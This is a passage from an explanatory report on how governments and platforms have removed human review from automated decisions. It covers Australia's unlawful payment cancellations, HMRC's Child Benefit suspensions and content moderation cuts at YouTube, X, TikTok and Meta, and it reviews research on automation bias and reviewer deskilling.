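The savings and the repayments also come years apart. Australia's government could include Robodebt's savings in its 2015 budget, but the last compensation is due in 2028. Since the scheme started issuing letters at scale, the country has changed prime minister twice and governing party once. An official who removes a check will often have left the post before the government has to repay anyone.

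People inside the agencies saw problems. Colleen Taylor, a frontline worker in Australia, took her concerns to the head of her department, and the royal commissioner praised her for it. But a compliance officer who reads files and rings employers finds errors routinely, so the department can learn about them without relying on anyone's courage. Once the department had removed those checks, it depended on complaints from people who often couldn't tell how it had calculated their debts.

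### Australia after Robodebt: a check that nobody built

In 2022, the year Australia set up the royal commission, parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of job seekers who don't meet conditions such as attending appointments. But iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the agencies didn't update the computer system, which kept cancelling payments for more than two years without anyone exercising that discretion. It cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025).

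The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found the cancellations unlawful and their likely effect on job seekers "profound, if not catastrophic". The same law required the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to set up safeguards for its digital systems, and more than three years later it hadn't done so. The numbers are far smaller than Robodebt's, but the case is useful because Parliament created a check and the agencies left it out of the software without anyone deciding to abolish it. The department's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* promises compensation and an end to automated decisions where the law requires a person to decide.

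### Britain drops a check for want of staff

In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, removed a human check from its process for finding Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC pays the benefit to 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK, and it looked for those who had left by matching its records with airline passenger data. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes a 2024 pilot in which experienced staff first looked each person up in the payroll tax system. If the person still had a job in the UK, HMRC left the claim alone. This check removed 13% of the matches, and HMRC found an ineligible claim in 61% of the enquiries it then opened.

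HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full rollout in August 2025, but they weren't available in time. It used temporary staff instead, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. In a written answer published by the UK Parliament (2025), a minister said HMRC had left out the check "in order to streamline the process". Operational staff made the decision at a workshop, with no formal assessment of the risk.

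By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. Some had cancelled a trip after checking in. Others had flown out and come back by ferry, or had flown from Northern Ireland and returned by road through Ireland. Travellers to most of Europe got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

By April 2026, HMRC had found 38% of the claimants ineligible, and 3% of the claims were still open. It had either confirmed the rest as eligible or dropped them after a payroll check. A simplified version of that check, which HMRC brought back in late October, cleared 5,327 people, so the original check would probably have spared most of them. The missing check was not the only reason the success rate fell from the pilot's level, because HMRC also made it easier to pass by starting to accept confirmation by telephone.

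HMRC says that it didn't automate these decisions, because a member of staff made each suspension. That is accurate, but having a person involved can guarantee little. Staff could leave a payment alone, but they no longer had to check the record most likely to show that they should.

The check would have required little staff time. At ten minutes per person, checking all 23,794 people would have taken about 4,000 hours. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the rollout, which at ten minutes each would have taken about 3,750 hours, not counting the work of reinstating payments. But as of April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. That is 23 pence for each of the roughly 14,000 claimants whose payments it had suspended without good cause. HMRC put the gross savings from the rollout at £60 million. An agency that looked only at the compensation and the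 savings would have little reason to restore the check.

HMRC did restore the check, and much faster than Australia or Michigan did. Calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 19% in early November, while complaints about Child Benefit checks in general stayed flat. Newspapers and members of parliament took up the cases in October, and within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries and started reinstating payments. When it resumed enquiries in March 2026, it checked payroll records first, gave people a month to respond before suspending anything, and opened no more than 50 new cases a week. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case.

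## Shrinking the workforce: content moderation

At ten minutes a case, HMRC could have checked all 23,794 of its suspended Child Benefit claims in about 4,000 staff hours. Checking one day's TikTok video uploads at the same rate would take almost 17 million hours. TikTok gets 100 million uploads a day, Alistair Law, its director of public policy for northern Europe, told the UK parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). At that volume a platform can't have people look at everything, so it has to choose which posts a person sees. Since 2022 several of the largest platforms have cut the staff who do this work or announced plans to rely on fewer of them.

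### From upload to appeal

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules on what people may post. TikTok's software scans each video at upload, removes many of those that break the rules before anyone has watched them, and refers some others to human moderators. A video that passes the scan goes through moderation again when it reaches certain numbers of views, since a mistake does more damage the more people see it. Facebook uses software to rank its reviewers' queue so that they see the potentially most harmful posts first.

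If the software removes a post that follows the rules, the user can appeal, and EU law gives them six months to do so. If it leaves up a post that breaks the rules, the platform may only find out when somebody reports it.

Before 2020, YouTube's software mostly flagged suspicious videos, and people decided what to do with them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020, so a large share of what the software flagged must have been harmless. YouTube also trained the software on the reviewers' decisions.

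If a moderator costs $10 an hour and needs 30 seconds per video, having people watch every upload would cost TikTok about $3 billion a year. In a letter to the committee, TikTok (2026) reported spending $2 billion in 2025 on all of trust and safety, the industry's name for this work. If software passes only 1% of uploads to people, the cost of human review falls to about $30 million. Software is expensive to build, but running it on one more video costs very little, while each extra video reviewed by a person costs about eight cents. Human review is therefore likely to be the largest cost that rises with volume, and a manager can reduce it in an afternoon by changing the threshold for sending videos to people.

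### The people in the queue

Most moderators work for contractors. In October 2022 Twitter, now X, had 2,720 moderators, of whom 107 were its own employees. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). A platform that uses contractors can cut human review without laying off its own staff.

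Content moderators work fast. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in The Verge on Facebook moderators at a contractor's office in Phoenix, Arizona. One spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, and auditors measured this by rechecking a sample of each moderator's decisions.

This is better than the scorecards at Cigna, which measured only speed, but it still gives moderators a reason to guess what the auditor would say, even when they think the rule produces the wrong result. If auditors recheck 50 decisions a week, three disagreements put a moderator below 95%. The employer can also time every decision but audits only a few, so the incentive problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described applies here too. Law acknowledged to MPs that human moderation often involves trading speed against accuracy.

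The material can injure the people who review it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Platforms now give this as a reason for automating. Law said TikTok's moderators were seeing 76% less graphic violent or sexual content than before, but he did not give the number of items or say how the remaining moderators' workload had changed. Sparing people this material is still good in itself, and insurers and benefits agencies have no equivalent argument for cutting review.

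Unions dispute that automation removes people from the work. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union, which represented 200 TikTok workers at the time, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) that behind AI lay "the very human exploitation of content moderators in the Global South". Software needs people to label examples, so cheaper work elsewhere may partly replace a job cut in London.

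### What happened when YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its reviewers home. YouTube chose to let its software remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them would not break its rules. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

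The table compares the last quarter before the change took full effect with the first full quarter after it. The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeals and extremism figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the number of restored videos from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

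| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

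Users were about as likely to appeal as before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. YouTube normally gives a channel a strike for breaking its rules, but for videos that no person had reviewed, it withheld the strike unless it was very confident. This gave creators less reason to appeal, so some probably didn't contest wrongful removals.

The number of wrongful removals was therefore probably well above 161,000. The 50% success rate would imply 5.7 million if the appealed videos were typical of all those removed, but the actual number was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. Data on appeals can't narrow this range.

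The missing reviewers explain only part of the increase in errors. YouTube also deliberately removed more videos, accepting lower accuracy in areas such as child safety and violent extremism to catch more violations. With its reviewers at home, it could instead have removed only the videos its software was surest about, which would have led to fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. People may also have uploaded different kinds of videos during lockdown.

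In September 2020 YouTube began bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". YouTube said it was assigning returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most impact.

Facebook also sent its reviewers home that March, and in some areas it had the opposite problem. It acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter, down from 1.7 million in the first, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*. Much of the decline came before the reviewers left, since Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019 and reviewers worked normally for most of the first quarter of 2020. But Facebook's Guy Rosen attributed the second-quarter fall to having fewer reviewers. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community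 Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to judge these posts and to help its software find copies of them. In the same quarter, the number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, mainly because it had expanded and improved its software in several languages.

Facebook also became less able to detect its own mistakes. It couldn't always offer appeals, and it couldn't calculate how common nudity and graphic violence were on the site, because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over some kinds of measurement. YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals, so its errors appear in the figures. A platform that cuts appeals along with reviewers could make just as many errors but report fewer reversals.

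### X cuts reviewers and engineers together

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later required the company to disclose its staffing and published the answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| X's staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
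| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X cut its safety engineers by 80% and its moderators by 13% overall. This looks more like a general reduction in safety spending than a switch to automation, because X would have needed its safety engineers to replace moderators with software.

The median time X took to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts and from 16 to 28 for direct messages. Staff cuts were probably not the only cause, because reports also became more frequent. X received about 865,000 in the nine months before the sale and 830,000 in the seven months after it, an increase of roughly 23% in the daily rate.

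There is some evidence that harm rose as well. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks extremism, found that the weekly average of antisemitic posts in English rose from 6,204 to 12,762 after the sale. But X also let thousands of banned users return, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct whom eSafety understood to be in Australia. Nobody can separate the effect of having fewer moderators from the effect of these users' return.

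### TikTok: 400 jobs and a letter to Parliament

TikTok cut several hundred jobs in Malaysia in October 2024 and announced cuts to its UK moderation and safety teams the same month. A spokesperson said automated technology was then removing 80% of the content that broke TikTok's rules. In 2025 the company proposed cutting more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London, and moderators in Dublin and Berlin told reporters they were at risk too, according to Channel 103. Law told MPs that TikTok completed the cuts at the end of 2025 and that they also affected staff in south-east Asia.

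By Law's account, some of these people labelled examples for AI systems that no longer needed them, and others trained colleagues to interpret the rules, rather than deciding cases themselves. The remaining moderators now specialise in subjects that need judgment.

TikTok says it didn't make the cuts to save money. In a letter quoted by DIGIT, Law wrote that the proposals were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation, and that automation now accounted for 86% of removals. The company expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024 and says it spent $2 billion in 2025. If both figures are right, it may have moved money from people to software without reducing the total. But the figures are round, and TikTok hasn't said what they include.

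Opponents focused on the lack of evidence. In an open letter reported in TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*, union leaders and safety campaigners accused TikTok of "sacrificing online safety" and asked Parliament to investigate. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked TikTok how it would protect users, and in November 2025 she said the company had "come up empty", as Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports. The committee said TikTok had not shared its data or its risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). Law later said TikTok had tested the changes before making them and had given some of the results directly to Ofcom, the UK regulator.

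At the March 2026 hearing, MPs raised a police report that sex offenders were using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing certain acts on livestreams. Daniel Zeichner, a member of the committee, said a human being would have spotted this instantly. A person watching the right stream probably would have, but neither TikTok nor the police said whether moderators had been watching such streams before the cuts. The case is therefore evidence of a serious failure, but not that the cuts caused it.

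After the hearing TikTok sent the committee these figures.

| TikTok worldwide | October–December 2024 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Removed for misinformation | about 1.3 million | about 2.8 million |
| Removed before any user reported them | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone viewed them | 80.1% | 93.0% |

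The increase in removals before any views is a large improvement in speed if the removals were correct, but the letter doesn't report error rates, appeals or reversals. On their own, YouTube's 2020 removal figures would also have looked like progress. Removals for misinformation more than doubled, which could mean that TikTok had more misinformation, caught more of it or removed more videos by mistake.

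TikTok's figures also can't show how well moderation worked after the London staff had gone, because the company finished cutting those jobs at the end of the later quarter. The figures mostly describe moderation while the cuts were under way.

Some of the numbers also don't match. TikTok wrote that the 175.3 million videos it removed were 0.5% of those published. That implies about 380 million new videos a day, nearly four times the 100 million that Law gave MPs. The two figures may count different things, but an outsider can't calculate an error rate without knowing which one to divide by.

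### Meta's case for fewer outside moderators

Meta has published the strongest evidence in favour of automation. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years as it introduced more advanced AI. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

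The result on sexual solicitation matters most because it covers both missed violations and wrongful removals. A platform can catch more violations just by removing more posts, as YouTube did in 2020, or reduce wrongful removals just by removing fewer. A system that reduces both errors is better at moderation. Meta's new tools use large language models, which are far more capable than the software YouTube relied on in 2020, so YouTube's experience is a weak guide to how they will perform.

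Meta chose which results to publish, however, and didn't give the sample sizes or explain how it defined a mistake. Solicitation and scams may also be easier for software to classify than satire or a slur that a minority group uses about itself. Meta promised to deploy the systems only once they had consistently outperformed its current methods. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) treated this condition as already met.

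Meta did not give cost as a reason, but Social Media Today noted that the announcement came days after reports that the company planned to cut up to 20% of its staff. Meta says people will keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

Moderators' main job may become checking the system as a whole. Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, wrote in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (November 2026) that automated systems decide practically every eligible item within a defined area of moderation unless the law requires a person, and that human effort has moved to sampling decisions and estimating their quality. A post outside the sample then gets no human review unless the user appeals. The moderators who check the sample share a rulebook, training and tools with the system, so they may miss the errors it makes.

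### What Europe's transparency reports reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish every six months how many moderators they have for each language, how much moderation they automate, how accurate the automation is, and how many users complained and won. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision that affects a user to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that eight social media platforms sent 630 million records in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

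The reports for that half-year were the first to use a common EU template, so outsiders should have been able to compare companies. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

Even the reported share of automated decisions can vary by source. *Trading nuance for scale* notes that X told the database it moderated entirely by hand, while its own reports described automated tools. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found a similar mismatch at Facebook and Instagram. A decision labelled "manual" could still have been rubber-stamped, and the number of moderators for a language doesn't show their caseload or whether they also cover other languages.

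Accuracy rates are easy to misread because so few posts break the rules. In a set of a million videos, 5,000 (0.5%) might be violations. If the software catches 4,500 of them and also removes 0.5% of the innocent videos, or 4,975, it makes the right decision on 99.45% of videos, yet more than half of its removals are wrong. Software that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) therefore argues that accuracy is the wrong measure for such lopsided data. Two better measures are precision, the share of removals that are correct (47% in this example), and recall, the share of violations that the software catches (90%).

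The new template includes all three measures, but platforms calculate them themselves, and the law neither defines accuracy nor requires platforms to set a target for it in advance. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison point out that a target would let outsiders use reversals to test whether a platform had met it, because successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If YouTube had promised in 2020 that 99% of its removals would be correct, restoring 1.4% of them would have shown that it had probably broken the promise.

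### Automating the review of new features

Meta has also automated checks on its own products. Before it launches a feature or changes an algorithm, it assesses the risks to privacy and society. In 2025 the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to Fortune (2025).

OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) describes the new process. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team checks for itself that it has met the requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues", but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people, violent content and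 AI safety.

Meta's Rob Sherman told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write the rules in advance and a system applies them, so staff don't have to remember each one. Cigna made a similar point about PxDx, but in both systems nobody examines the individual case.

Automating moderation is hard to avoid because there are so many posts, but Meta launches far fewer features, and each launch can affect billions of people. Suppose a human assessment costs $5,000 in staff time and a harmful launch would cost Meta $50 million in fines and repairs. Assessments pay for themselves if one in 10,000 prevents such a launch. If each assessment also delays a launch, at a cost of $500,000 in lost revenue, about one in 100 has to prevent a harmful launch. Avoiding delays is therefore a much stronger financial reason to automate than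 saving on reviewers' salaries. The questionnaire removes the delay, but the team that answers it wants to launch the product, and the system can only assess the risks that the team describes.

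## What reviewers do under load

The earlier calculations assumed that a nurse with 12 minutes per file catches 80% of the software's errors. Psychologists have measured real detection rates since the 1990s. They give people a task and a machine's advice, make some of the advice wrong, and count the errors people miss.

### Following wrong advice

In the late 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button at each of 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

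The aid gave no alert for six events and a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18, Skitka reports in *Automation*. The version published in 1999 gave these rates as 41% and 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

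Researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. Dana Reyes's reviewer could make both, because the software's summary leaves out the physiotherapy and proposes a denial.

The students still performed better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. An employer who tracked only total accuracy might never have noticed that the detection rate for the events the aid missed had dropped from 97% to 59%.

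Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, and neither did ordering students to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Students who learned about the two kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. An insurer that adds a second signature or a warning label to its denials may therefore gain little.

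Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight described by Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other ways to check for a fire. Afterwards the same pilots said the warning alone wasn't enough to justify a shutdown.

### Radiologists with a fallible assistant

The mammogram experiment that the EDPS summarises is more relevant to medical review, because its 27 participants were radiologists judging the kind of image they read at work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told the radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category on the standard scale of suspicion for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

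| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are huge, but the experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. Few hospitals would keep a real system that was wrong 30% of the time. The table also compares good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap exists because good advice helped.

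In a later pilot study, ten professional mammogram readers judged a set of cases unaided, then judged them again after six weeks with a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images than in the unaided round.

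The tool's false alarms did not cause the same harm. On 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without it. The harm in this study came from missing alerts, which matters for any pipeline in which people review only what the software flags.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, but the effect is in the same direction as in the mammogram results.

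*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that looked for it but didn't find it. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the nine hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that such workers hurry because they want to finish as many tasks as possible. A throughput target gives an insurance reviewer the same motive, so she may behave more like those workers than her medical training would suggest.

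### Current language models

Software that writes fluent summaries might be more persuasive than a coloured box on an X-ray. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

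Doctors don't always defer to language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment with written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. The doctors might have done better if they had followed the model more closely, so people can lose accuracy by trusting software too little as well as too much.

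*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers checked whether doctors using the chatbot were simply adopting its text. Their clinical notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it, in everything from history-taking to treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial didn't plant errors in the chatbot's output, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

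How researchers count errors also affects the results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors wrong advice about breast images and counted every answer that matched it as automation bias, though some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided. Experiments that also measure performance without AI, like the ten-reader mammography study, therefore show the size of the effect most clearly.

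### When errors become rare

Better software gives wrong advice less often, but it may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people will fall "asleep at the wheel" in this way.

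People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is advising them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search simulated baggage for targets, and varied how many bags contained one. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to it too.

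There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets. After a long run of empty bags, people may get into the habit of answering "no" before they have finished looking. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect as a shift in criterion, meaning searchers demand more evidence before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that attention was the main problem.

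For a reviewer of proposed denials, the rare target is a wrongful denial. In the review formula, d (the detection rate) falls as p (the software's error rate) falls. The share of targets that Wolfe's searchers found fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%. Suppose the nurse's detection rate falls by the same proportion, from 80% to 60%, when the software's error rate improves from 5% to 0.5%. She now corrects three errors in 1,000 files instead of 40. Each correction costs about $6,700 instead of $500, and about $1,700 of that $6,700 comes from her lower detection rate.

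Patients are still better off in this example, because only two wrongful denials in 1,000 get past her instead of ten. Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when the software makes fewer, but the gain in accuracy can easily outweigh that loss. The danger is that an organisation keeps relying on the old detection rate, for example when a new kind of fax pushes the software's error rate back up to 5%. Applying the baggage results to insurance files also assumes that the two tasks are similar, and reading a medical record isn't a visual search for a single object.

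Sending only uncertain cases to people counteracts the effect by concentrating the errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain an error and 40 of those are among the 200 files the software is least sure about. If reviewers see only those 200, one in five of their files contains an error, which should keep them alert. The other ten errors are spread over 800 files, so they are much harder for an auditor to find by sampling. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting mammograms in this way may change how readily radiologists flag an abnormality, without their knowing.

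The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven changes, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only one improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It added bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Yin and colleagues' proposal to plant errors in the queue and pay for each catch would give reviewers similar practice. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

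### Less time for each case

Nobody can open a medical record in the 1.2 seconds ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, so reviewers working at that speed catch almost none of the errors that only the record would reveal. It is harder to predict what happens when reviewers have enough time to look but not enough to be thorough.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, sometimes under time pressure. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments with AI advice, their revised estimate crossed a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38.

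Those 38 reversals were about 7% of the 560 assessments, and the rate was the same with and without time pressure. But the experts' estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. The 7% probably understates how often they gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. The comparison between the two conditions also rests on a small, filtered dataset, with no formal statistical test. An insurance reviewer might do worse, since she usually sees the software's proposal before forming her own view.

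AI advice can also take up time. In the ten-reader mammography study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for images with no AI prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more, though images with many prompts may just be harder to read. Still, a manager who cuts the time per case because a new tool is supposed to speed up the work could be doing so when reviewers have more to check.

Workers' accounts suggest this happens in insurance claims. Ahmad Jackson, who worked in the claims department of a large American insurer, said its AI often misclassified new claims and wrote faulty summaries, so adjusters had to redirect the files and correct the summaries. "It's implementing more work onto the adjusters," he told Wired, as quoted in TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026). Sandy Avina, a former adjuster, described how a smudge on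 a document leads the AI to invent a detail, a mistake much like the one in Reyes's file.

Employment of American claims adjusters fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. If the amount of work for people had stayed the same, each remaining adjuster would have had about 27% more to do. But insurers also automated many simple claims. Lemonade, an insurer built around automation, says software handles about 55% of its claims. The employment figures therefore don't show whether adjusters' caseloads rose, fell or became harder.

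The job-review site Glassdoor found that 98% of adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest share of any occupation it examined. People who post reviews are not a random sample, and some may fear for their jobs. Jackson's account shows that adjusters do catch errors, but it can't show how many they miss.

### Do reviewers lose the skill?

A reviewer who relies on software for years might forget how to decide without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The tool was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, compares the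 examinations these doctors did without AI before and after the tool arrived.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the tool, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the tool on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is no better than before they had it.

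The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. The patients differed somewhat, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each examination. The increase may overstate the extra work, because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed doctors for diagnostic cases.

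Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits. A Norwegian trial supports this interpretation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

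| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group of Norwegian doctors performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. They had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. However, the two studies used different measures, and some of the inexperienced Norwegians did only a few examinations in the last phase, so a small lasting effect is still possible.

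Even a temporary effect matters to an organisation that automates most cases and leaves the rest to people, because its reviewers switch between assisted and unassisted work, as the Polish doctors did. Neither study covers people who have never done the job without software. Glassdoor found that advertisements for entry-level adjusters had halved since 2025, so fewer people may learn to assess a claim unaided.

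### The screeners who overrode a faulty score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better than the students and radiologists. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the software wrong data, so some scores were too high or too low.

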